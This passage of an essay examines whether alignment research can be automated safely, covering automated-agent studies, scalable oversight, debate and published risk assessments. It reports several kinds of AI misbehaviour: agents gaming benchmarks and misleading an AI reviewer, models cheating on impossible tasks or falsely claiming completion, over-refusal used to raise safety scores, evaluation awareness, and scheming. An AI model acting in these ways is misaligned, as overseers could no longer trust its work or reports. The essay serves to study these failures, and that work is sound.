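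The result is striking for so little data, but both figures come from the Petri audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, while Anthropic's own training had many other aims. Chen and colleagues note that the comparison covers only the ten failures they measured. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Would success carry over to problems without scores?

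Both teams say they picked their problems because a computer could score them. Anthropic writes that it "deliberately chose a problem that is unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Chen and colleagues list measurable success among their reasons for studying these failures, and warn that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

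Wen and colleagues nevertheless argue that a general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would help with research that nobody can score. Agents would first use hidden answers to find a training method that reliably makes a strong student outperform its weak teacher. People would then replace the weak teacher on a fuzzy task, such as judging whether a research project is well planned. If the method still worked, the model would judge such projects better than the people who trained it, and it could supervise other AI researchers.

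The best argument for this plan is that the finished method doesn't need the answer key. Researchers could use hidden answers to develop a training method and then apply it to research without known answers, just as doctors can check a cheap blood test against biopsies and then use it on patients who never have a biopsy.

Doctors who apply a trial's results to new patients need reason to think that those patients resemble the ones in the trial. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar objection to training AI systems on easy-to-check tasks in the hope that they will get better at hard-to-check ones. If nobody can evaluate performance on the hard task, nobody can measure whether the training carried over. Researchers would need either a theory good enough to predict whether it will or a better way to evaluate the hard task directly.

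In the April results, two methods did very well on chat data and well on maths. On code, one recovered about half the gap and the other did harm. Wen and colleagues could tell them apart because they had the answers for code. They also attributed the failure to the student's poor guesses about code, but they needed the answers to know those guesses were poor. A team without answers might have used either method and believed it was working.

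Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give more direct evidence that such failures can go unnoticed. They studied ways to get true answers from a model using either no correct labels or only labels for easier questions. They then added complications that real problems are likely to have:

- The examples differ in some way that is more noticeable than whether they are true.
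- One kind of example, such as malicious computer commands, is rare or missing from the training data.
- Some of the questions have no right answer.

No method reliably handled all of these complications. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions, one method marked all the liberal opinions as correct. Canavan and colleagues warn that standard benchmarks without these complications would probably make the methods look better than they are.

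Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't refute the plan. But one of the agents' best methods in the April study, with a PGR of 0.93, begins with a technique they did test. The technique searches inside the student for a pattern that treats opposite answers consistently. Truth should produce such a pattern, but other things can produce one too.

Human teachers' mistakes may also differ from those of small models. Burns and colleagues point out that future AI systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think, whereas their large models had no special training in imitating small ones. AI systems may therefore be more likely to copy a human teacher's errors than the experiments suggest.

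Suppose people label the conversations from the invented deception paper, and all of them mistake true but misleading statements for honest ones. One strong student might work out what they meant by deception and correct their labels, while another might learn to predict exactly what they would say. The first student would score higher against an answer key, but if the labelers had no key, they would see it disagreeing with them and might well conclude that the second was better.

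Researchers can make these experiments more like open-ended research by using fuzzy problems that have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, with the experts' verdicts as the hidden answer key. They also suggest finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ended. Both would be better practice for judging open-ended research than chat preferences are. But they can include only questions that someone has settled, which may be easier to judge than the rest.

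The two Anthropic studies are therefore strong evidence that AI agents can make fast, cheap progress on alignment problems that have a good score, and fair evidence that the methods they find often work on similar problems. They are much weaker evidence that the methods would work where no score exists, because the researchers used scores to choose the methods and to find where they failed.

### The judgements that people kept

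In both studies, people decided what to measure, and their choice greatly affected what the agents found. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of using only one benchmark instead of several. On *prompt injection*, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were working on, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. In a larger test on *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, almost none of the progress on one benchmark carried over to the rest.

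People also had to foresee how a model could get a good score without becoming more useful. The easiest way to look safe is to refuse more requests. In a run that tackled ten failures at once on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points but failed the researchers' checks because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored under 22. Without that check, the researchers would have reported the higher score for a less helpful model.

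In the main study, training on each of the ten failures also made models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because its test was too small to distinguish drops of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Someone had to decide how much loss was acceptable and how large a test to run, and a different choice could have changed which methods won.

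A higher score didn't always mean better behaviour either. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
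| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and on deception the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one. Chen and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from only eight methods. The benefit may level off, or it may keep growing too slowly for this test to detect.

People also had to decide what counted as cheating. In the August study, AI monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans. Some did more than one. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none was the method that the researchers reported. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the figure includes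 only what the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues say that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

Several of these tricks would be good practice in other circumstances. Repeating an experiment is sensible if the researcher reports the average, but reporting only the best result is misleading. Running a program is the obvious way to find out whether it works. It was cheating in the April study only because the aim was to learn from a weak teacher, and it was possible to score well without doing that.

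*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes general hacks, such as editing the grading program, from hacks that are specific to one task. Anyone can recognise the first kind, but recognising the second requires knowing what real progress on the task would look like. In one example, an image classifier has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. An agent can score well by freezing an already trained classifier and matching each new image to the closest category average. This avoids forgetting because the frozen part never learns anything new. An engineer who just needed a working classifier might be happy with this, but a researcher studying how models learn would reject it.

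Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. This supports the view that evaluation is easier than generation, but they already had a PGR for every method when they began reading. They also conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good tests. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents eventually design the tests as well, a flaw in a test will spread to all the research that relies on it.

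Finally, people had to interpret the results. Wen and colleagues think the production trial failed because they didn't draw out the model's preferences properly. A sceptic might say the agents had found tricks that suit small models and a particular set of data. Anthropic has held-out labels for those data, so it could help settle this by drawing out the preferences better and scoring the method again. Without an answer key, the two explanations would be much harder to tell apart, and the researchers might not have noticed that the method had failed.

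## Do plans to automate alignment research depend on evaluation being easier?

In Anthropic's experiments, people chose the problems, built the scoring and interpreted the results, while AI agents looked for methods. Plans to automate alignment research would gradually give the agents those other jobs too, mainly for speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith worries that AI systems will do most of the work of making AI more capable while people, who are slower and scarcer, still do most of the work of making it safe. Unless developers held back, the people would probably run out of time.

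### From a "minimal viable product" to an automated researcher

In 2022, Leike suggested that people might not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research on more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try more things at once. Leike found alignment ideas easier to judge than to come up with, and wondered how good the best of 100 or a million ideas from a future model would be.

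The plan became a large project in 2023, when OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), the team had four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation for many important tasks, "including alignment research", and that this was why automation was so promising.

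By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and thought the automated researcher was close. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude already wrote almost all of the alignment team's research code, ran standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading. Claude models had also been passing the team's interview on research brainstorming since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leike still thought that people did not need to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) directly, and that they needed a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike expects them to be able to check such a model because it would work in their own field and at their own level.

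Bowkis and colleagues describe how the plan might continue after that. AI agents and human researchers study how to align the next, slightly more capable agent. They then produce an *overall safety assessment*, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely the new agent is to be safe. Here "safe" means that the agent is not *scheming*. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which helps to assess its successor.

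Someone has to judge research, or a researcher, at every step:

| Step | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|
| Build the first AI researcher | Is it scheming? |
| Choose what to study | Which directions deserve the effort? |
| Have agents run experiments and improve scores | Do the scores track what people care about? |
| Interpret the results | Would they hold outside the experiment, and for a more capable system? |
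| Combine the evidence | How likely is the next system to be scheming? |
| Put the next system to work | Can people judge its research well enough to assess its successor? |

None of these questions has an answer key, but the plan doesn't need evaluation to be easier than generation at every step. It could still be safe if checking took as long as the research itself, though it would be slow. Quick but unreliable checking would make it dangerous. To be safe, the plan needs evaluators who almost never accept bad work, which is a much stronger requirement than evaluation taking less time than research.

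This is demanding because the process repeats. If a developer has an independent 5% chance of deploying a scheming system in each round, the chance of deploying at least one over ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One such mistake could spoil the later rounds, because the scheming system would then help assess the next system.

### Working around a shortage of taste

Leike calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task and says Anthropic has made little progress on such tasks. The team spent much of 2025 trying to improve on them with *scalable oversight*, methods that use AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge well unaided. Leike doesn't know why this failed, but the team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct labels, so its techniques had little to add.

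Leike therefore thinks research taste could become the bottleneck, but suggests several ways around it. Developers could collect examples of good taste and train models on them. They could let models run many experiments, including ones that a person with better taste would have skipped, and filter the findings afterwards. They could also have models replicate the most interesting results many times.

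Each of these helps with part of the problem. Examples of good taste depend on the judgment of the people who choose them, and the safety researchers in the *TASTE* study often disagreed about proposals. Filtering still requires a score, or someone to decide which findings are interesting. Replication can show that a result was not a fluke, but repeating the experiment in the invented deception paper 50 times would not show whether the model had become more honest.

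Leike's other argument is that decisions about taste take up only a small part of researchers' time, so automating everything else would still help enormously. Suppose these decisions take 5 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes the other 95 days of work 100 times faster. The project then takes 5.95 days, which is about 17 times faster and supports Leike's point. But decisions about taste now take up 84% of the time, and no further automation of the rest could make the project more than 20 times faster. The calculation also holds only if each project needs no more judgement than before, although agents that run far more experiments will produce far more results to interpret.

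Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, objected in a comment on *Alignment is not solved* that the typical quality of a model's judgement is not the main problem. Pfau argued that although individual scientists often judge badly, people can trust science because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. This correction would largely disappear if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research in a field. Pfau added that judgement calls, such as how to organise code, what to plot and which patterns to mention, are spread through all research work, so nobody could pick them all out and check them separately.

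Leike agreed that correlated errors are a worry, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct repeated errors by changing the models' instructions. This is reasonable for errors that somebody notices, but people can't write an instruction to avoid an error they don't know about. Leike also thought that most of the small judgement calls don't matter much, which is probably true, but someone would still have to work out which ones do.

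Pfau also worried about models whose taste becomes too good for people to follow. A human researcher develops a feel for promising work over a career and often can't explain it. An agent that produces several papers' worth of research a week could develop such a feel much faster. People would then have to either let the agents choose what to study based on taste that people can't check, or give up much of the productivity that made automation attractive.

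### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds, by the questions people ask when they evaluate it:

- **Number-go-up:** did a clear numerical measure improve? Much research on making AI more capable is like this.
- **Normal science:** is the experimental result interesting, does the hypothesis fit the data, does it make new predictions that people can test, and is the maths right? Carlsmith's examples include biology, physics and mathematics.
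- **Conceptual research:** does the argument hold up when people think about it? Experiments and formal proofs can't settle most of the questions in philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

Anthropic's two experiments were close to number-go-up research, since the agents were trying to raise a score. Carlsmith thinks a lot of other alignment research resembles normal science, and he calls it empirical alignment research. Some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what a safety argument for a very capable system would have to show.

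A single project can involve all three. In the deception paper, the fall from 40% to 10% is a number. Testing whether the drop also appears in other models and situations is normal science. Whether a model that misleads buyers in a role-play is deceiving anyone is a largely conceptual question. Agents could do excellent work on the first two and still leave a developer unsure what the results mean.

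Carlsmith is optimistic about the empirical part mainly because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Their record of reaching agreement or making clear progress in conceptual fields is much weaker. But the record for normal science is good over decades, and much of that success came from later experiments that exposed earlier mistakes. Individual verdicts on new papers are often unreliable, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest for empirical questions that researchers can keep testing before anything important depends on the answer.

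The second reason for hope is that automated empirical research could improve evaluation. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it. Patients can't judge an operation themselves, so they mostly rely on the surgeon's training and past results. Similarly, people might trust an AI system's conceptual work if they understood how the system was trained, had studied how it behaves on tasks they can check, and could examine its internals for signs of deception. These are largely empirical subjects, so a huge amount of automated empirical research could help.

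If this works, people would need to evaluate the research on AI systems well enough to know when to trust those systems, but they would not need to find conceptual research easy to evaluate. This is an advantage over checking every argument directly, but someone still has to make the difficult judgement of whether good behaviour on tasks people can check is evidence of good work on tasks they can't. AI help with evaluating outputs may also be limited. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how it would enable ordinary crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

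Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that other fields have evaluation problems. These problems could slow the automation of capabilities research (research on making AI more powerful), and companies that want to automate science will spend a lot of money solving them. But mistakes may matter less in those fields, and the solutions could arrive too late for alignment researchers.

### When the real test is too dangerous

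Charlie Griffin, who works with Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment research may also lack a kind of feedback that capabilities research has. Researchers can often choose between a direct test and a safe one. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative, but a patient may die if the drug is harmful. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but researchers may learn little about what it does in a human body.

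Capabilities researchers have tests that are fairly direct and fairly safe. It is hard to judge whether a document about company culture is good, but a company can eventually see whether its profits rise. Similarly, nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an idea will improve a model, but developers can try it and see how the model does on benchmarks. Griffin claims only that observing the result of one experiment usually does no great harm, not that it is safe to automate capabilities research, which could produce a dangerous system.

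The most direct way to test whether a superintelligence is aligned would be to deploy it, but if it is misaligned, there might be no chance to fix it and try again. The safe alternative is to ask human evaluators whether the research looks good, but training a system to pass that test could teach it to produce research that only looks good. Griffin thinks the prospects for automated alignment research depend heavily on whether anyone can find tests between these extremes.

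The computer engineer Wei Dai compared capabilities and alignment research over a longer timescale in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He argued that even if every benchmark is flawed, people can eventually measure progress in capabilities by how much money AI earns, and later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. They have no such measure for alignment and must rely on human judgement, which may be mistaken. People can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable. Dai concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment, and that society would then need norms or laws to slow capabilities research down. Carlsmith basically agreed, replying that this was very possible.

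Another commenter objected that capabilities are hard to measure too, since developers often raise a model's benchmark scores more than its real abilities. The objection weakens the contrast over a few months, but less over several years, because by then customers find out what the models can do.

Alignment researchers can safely observe some outcomes. Current models mislead users, cheat on tests and break rules, and researchers can study these failures and usually repair the damage. When a reader raised the worry that developers were treating only the symptoms of misalignment, Leike cited, among other evidence, the millions of people who use the models every day. This is good evidence about a model that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance, but much weaker evidence about one that would misbehave only when it could get away with something serious, because until then it would look the same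 as an aligned model.

### How the plan could fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues build on Griffin's point in their argument against relying on the plan. They set aside the possibility that a scheming agent sabotages the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, because in that case people would at least know that they had failed. Their concern is a programme that appears to succeed but has not. The argument has five steps:

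1. The programme has to produce an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk and is *calibrated*. If a method is calibrated, about one in a hundred of the systems it gives a 1% chance of scheming really are scheming.
2. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, mainly judging how much each proxy reveals about alignment and combining results whose uncertainties are linked.
3. Because human judgement on these tasks is systematically wrong, assessments will contain errors that nobody catches, whether people or AI systems do the work.
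4. The errors are likely to be harder to catch when AI systems do the work.
5. People can't count on finding the errors later, because a wrong assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system first.

The third step also applies to human research, so it supports caution about alignment research in general. The case against automating that research depends on the fourth step, for which Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons.

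Their first reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The second is that AI systems may make mistakes no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might spot the file name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to check.

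The third reason is that agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. The fourth is that reviewers under pressure to approve thousands of papers will check each one less carefully and find it harder to trace links between the papers' assumptions. Finally, research on aligning a superintelligence may eventually use concepts or rules of thumb that people can't follow at all.

The earlier studies of AI judges support the claims about approval and shared mistakes fairly well, but the claim about arguments that nobody can follow is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models will sometimes fake success when they can't achieve it. The testers could easily recognise the false reports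 because they knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of real research often don't know whether an honest success was possible.

One commenter thought the paper exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. People who know that AI research often contains hidden flaws will trust it less, the commenter argued, just as they trust an unfamiliar contractor's work less than their own. They might learn only as much from millions of AI-written papers as from thousands of human ones. On this view, the main problem is wasted effort, and people's beliefs will mostly stay close to what they were.

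Discounting the evidence this way would prevent many of the mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues, but would also remove much of the benefit of automation. But people need to know roughly how large the discount should be. A reader who counts each AI-written paper as a tenth of a human-written one will still become far too confident if enough papers share the same flaw.

### Ten favourable papers

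An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is scheming, then read ten papers that each report a different kind of test of the model. Each paper has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, and all ten are favourable.

If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten would be favourable is 0.8¹⁰ for a safe model and 0.4¹⁰ for a scheming one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is scheming falls from 50% to

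0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. If it is false, the tests can't tell the difference, and each paper comes out favourable 80% of the time even if the model is scheming. The chance of ten favourable papers about a scheming model is then

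0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108.

For a safe model it is still 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.1074. So the chance that the model is scheming is 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.1074), or about 9%. That is roughly 90 times the first estimate, although no paper reported anything false.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
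| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

With one paper, the possible flaw hardly matters. After five, the two estimates are far apart, and after ten, more papers of the same sort add almost nothing. The chance of scheming can never fall below 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%.

The ten papers provide weak evidence mainly because they share an assumption. If each relied on a different, independent assumption, again with a 10% chance of being false, a scheming model would get a favourable result from each paper with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. Ten favourable papers would then leave about a 0.25% chance of scheming, even though each paper is as fallible as before.

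The example also suggests that effort would be most useful in checking the shared assumption. If new research cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming given the ten existing papers would fall to about 1%. More papers that relied on the assumption could not lower it that far, however many there were.

In practice, nobody tells the evaluator the 10% figure or what the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues note that some links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique for looking inside a model, while others are unknown. Checking papers in pairs may not reveal the unknown links. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match. Any two of these three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

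The links can also change. A commenter on the paper points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together. Their models fitted those years well but failed when prices fell. A more capable AI system could similarly invalidate many papers at once, for example by learning to influence its own training in a way that all of them had ruled out.

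An agent could pick out a few decisive papers for people to study closely, which would leave fewer links to trace. But people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers were decisive, which is itself a fuzzy task.

### A real safety assessment

Developers already publish documents much like the assessments in the plan. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on it, notes that Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low". The commentary also describes an error in a different part of the company's assessment. Anthropic changed its earlier rating for the risk of chemical and biological misuse after belatedly finding that one of its automated safeguards against such misuse had had a gap for eleven months.

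The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. One of them is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and not yet known to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that were deliberately designed to cause trouble suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
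- The particular training that the new models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Given the tests of the new models' alignment, it is unlikely.

Whether "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely" add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent the four claims are. Experience with earlier models, for example, is reassuring only if tests would have revealed misalignment in them. If the new models went through similar tests, a weakness in those tests would undermine the claims about both the earlier models and the new ones.

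One such weakness is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised this problem in March when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with the report about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, since evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. Anthropic's August report also lists more evaluation awareness than expected among its limitations.

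Researchers can test this assumption to some extent. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. Afterwards the model was both less aware and less misaligned. If it had only been behaving well for the test, one would expect it to become more misaligned. Leike's best guess is that evaluation awareness has played a fairly minor part in the measured progress. This is useful evidence about one model, but a more capable model might recognise tests in ways that are harder to find.

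Another of Anthropic's eight main claims is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has considered the important ways harm could occur. Like the claim that a large program has no bugs, this is much easier to disprove than to prove. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and included the review in the report, so AI systems already help judge the evidence about their own safety.

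In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

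A simple formula shows why the reasons matter when the conclusion is the same. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be misaligned, it has to be capable of causing one, and the safeguards have to fail:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(misaligned) × *P*(capable) × *P*(safeguards fail),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The following numbers are invented and are not estimates by Anthropic or METR:

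| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if the next model is certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor who trusts the alignment work | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Assessor who trusts the limits on capability | 40% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.1% | 20% |

The two assessors agree exactly about today's model but differ by a factor of 100 about its successor. Someone who compared only their conclusions would think an independent check had confirmed the first assessor's work.

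Jurkovic and colleagues based their judgement only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR says the company's feedback did not change the review's conclusions.

More access doesn't necessarily make the evidence easier to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data that Anthropic shared about how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR found that much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again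 agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders are in a worse position because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if they have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

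As models improve, their limited capability will become a weaker reason for confidence, and the plan to automate alignment research requires very capable models. Carlsmith expects that any AI system that could cause people to lose control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. If the research ability comes first, AI systems may for a time be able to do the research but still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. During that time, people could use the research and test ways of judging it while a wrong assessment would still be survivable. Nobody knows how long this period would last, and a developer would have to judge when it had ended.

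## How can research be judged better without an answer key?

Automating alignment research requires better ways of judging research while a wrong verdict would still be survivable. Some researchers want to give judges AI help. Others want to train AI systems on questions with known answers, or to examine how a piece of work was produced. Research funders have faced this problem for much longer, and some now draw lots when awarding grants.

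### Asking an AI system for flaws

Critique is the simplest form of scalable oversight. One AI system produces a piece of work, another looks for flaws, and a person checks the flaws it reports. In the invented deception paper, a reviewer looking for statements that are true but misleading might have to read all 500 conversations. A critic could point to one that the AI judge marked as honest, even though the seller mentions that a car had one careful owner and leaves out that it had been in a crash. The reviewer could confirm the omission in a minute.

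In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested how many errors AI critics find by planting 100 in ten psychology papers, changing some passages and deleting others. Litvak then ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best model caught 71 of the errors, for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst tool caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit came from using different models.

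All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that there might be unreported ones. A critic would have the same difficulty if the deception paper had reported only the best of 20 training methods tried.

Critics also raise false alarms, which waste reviewers' time. The best model made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were right. Scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues did check AI criticisms of real papers. Most of the mistaken criticisms came from understanding the subfield's methods poorly, losing track of long papers and their supplements, or treating minor issues as serious.

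Authors can use critics before anyone else judges the work. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots that offered authors feedback from a Google tool at two 2026 conferences, STOC and ICML. It reports that 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Theory papers suit this kind of help because an author can usually tell whether a gap in a proof is real.

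A critic that finds more flaws doesn't necessarily help people judge better. In the 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described training critic models at OpenAI on code with bugs that people had inserted. The critics became much better at finding such bugs. But when people used them to judge whether a program was correct without running it, their accuracy rose too little to rule out chance. Those models are now old, and Leike expected stronger ones to show a clearer effect.

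Leike's team also tried making the work itself easier to check. They trained one model to solve school maths problems correctly and another to write convincing wrong solutions, while a small model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. Training only for correct answers made people less accurate at judging them. However, the model trained to be easier to check solved fewer problems than it could have.

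### Splitting the question up

*Decomposition* means replacing a hard question with several easier ones. "Does this method reduce deception in language models?" might become:

- Did the code train and test the model as the paper describes?
- Do people agree with the AI judge about which conversations are deceptive?
- Does the drop also appear in other models and situations?
- Is the trained model less inclined to deceive, or just worse at it?

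Different people or AI systems can answer these questions, or split them again. *Iterated amplification* also uses the combined answers to train a system that answers the original question directly. That system can then help with harder questions.

Small chances of error add up when many answers all have to be right. If a conclusion depends on 20 subquestions and a judge has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this by basing its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. Someone could measure both rates for the question about the code by planting errors in the code, but nobody knows either rate for the question about what the model is inclined to do.

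### Letting two systems argue

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge. Call them Alice and Bob:

1. Alice claims that the training made the car seller more honest.
2. Bob replies that the AI judge overlooks misleading omissions, so the drop from 40% to 10% proves little.
3. Alice answers that the judge does count omissions as deception.
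4. Bob picks out a conversation with an obvious omission that the judge marked as honest.
5. The human judge reads that conversation and decides who is right about it.

The judge never has to read the other 499 conversations. If each claim in an argument depends on ten others, there are 1,000 claims three levels down, but a debate can reach a decision by following one path to a single claim. This saves a lot of work as long as Bob can find the weak point.

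The main recent experiments on debate used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure whether it made judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI system argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions.

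Debate raised these judges' accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to only slightly above it. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to rule out a true accuracy of 50% after debate. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, so adding more judges of the same kind doesn't reliably help.

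Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had weaker models mark stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, the judge did better after hearing from a critic than after hearing only the answer's author. The judge gained 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers.

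Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings of critic and judge, judges did less of their own checking after the critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit for less money. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. It would also be hard to apply to open-ended research, because finding out whether the critic is better than the judge requires an answer key.

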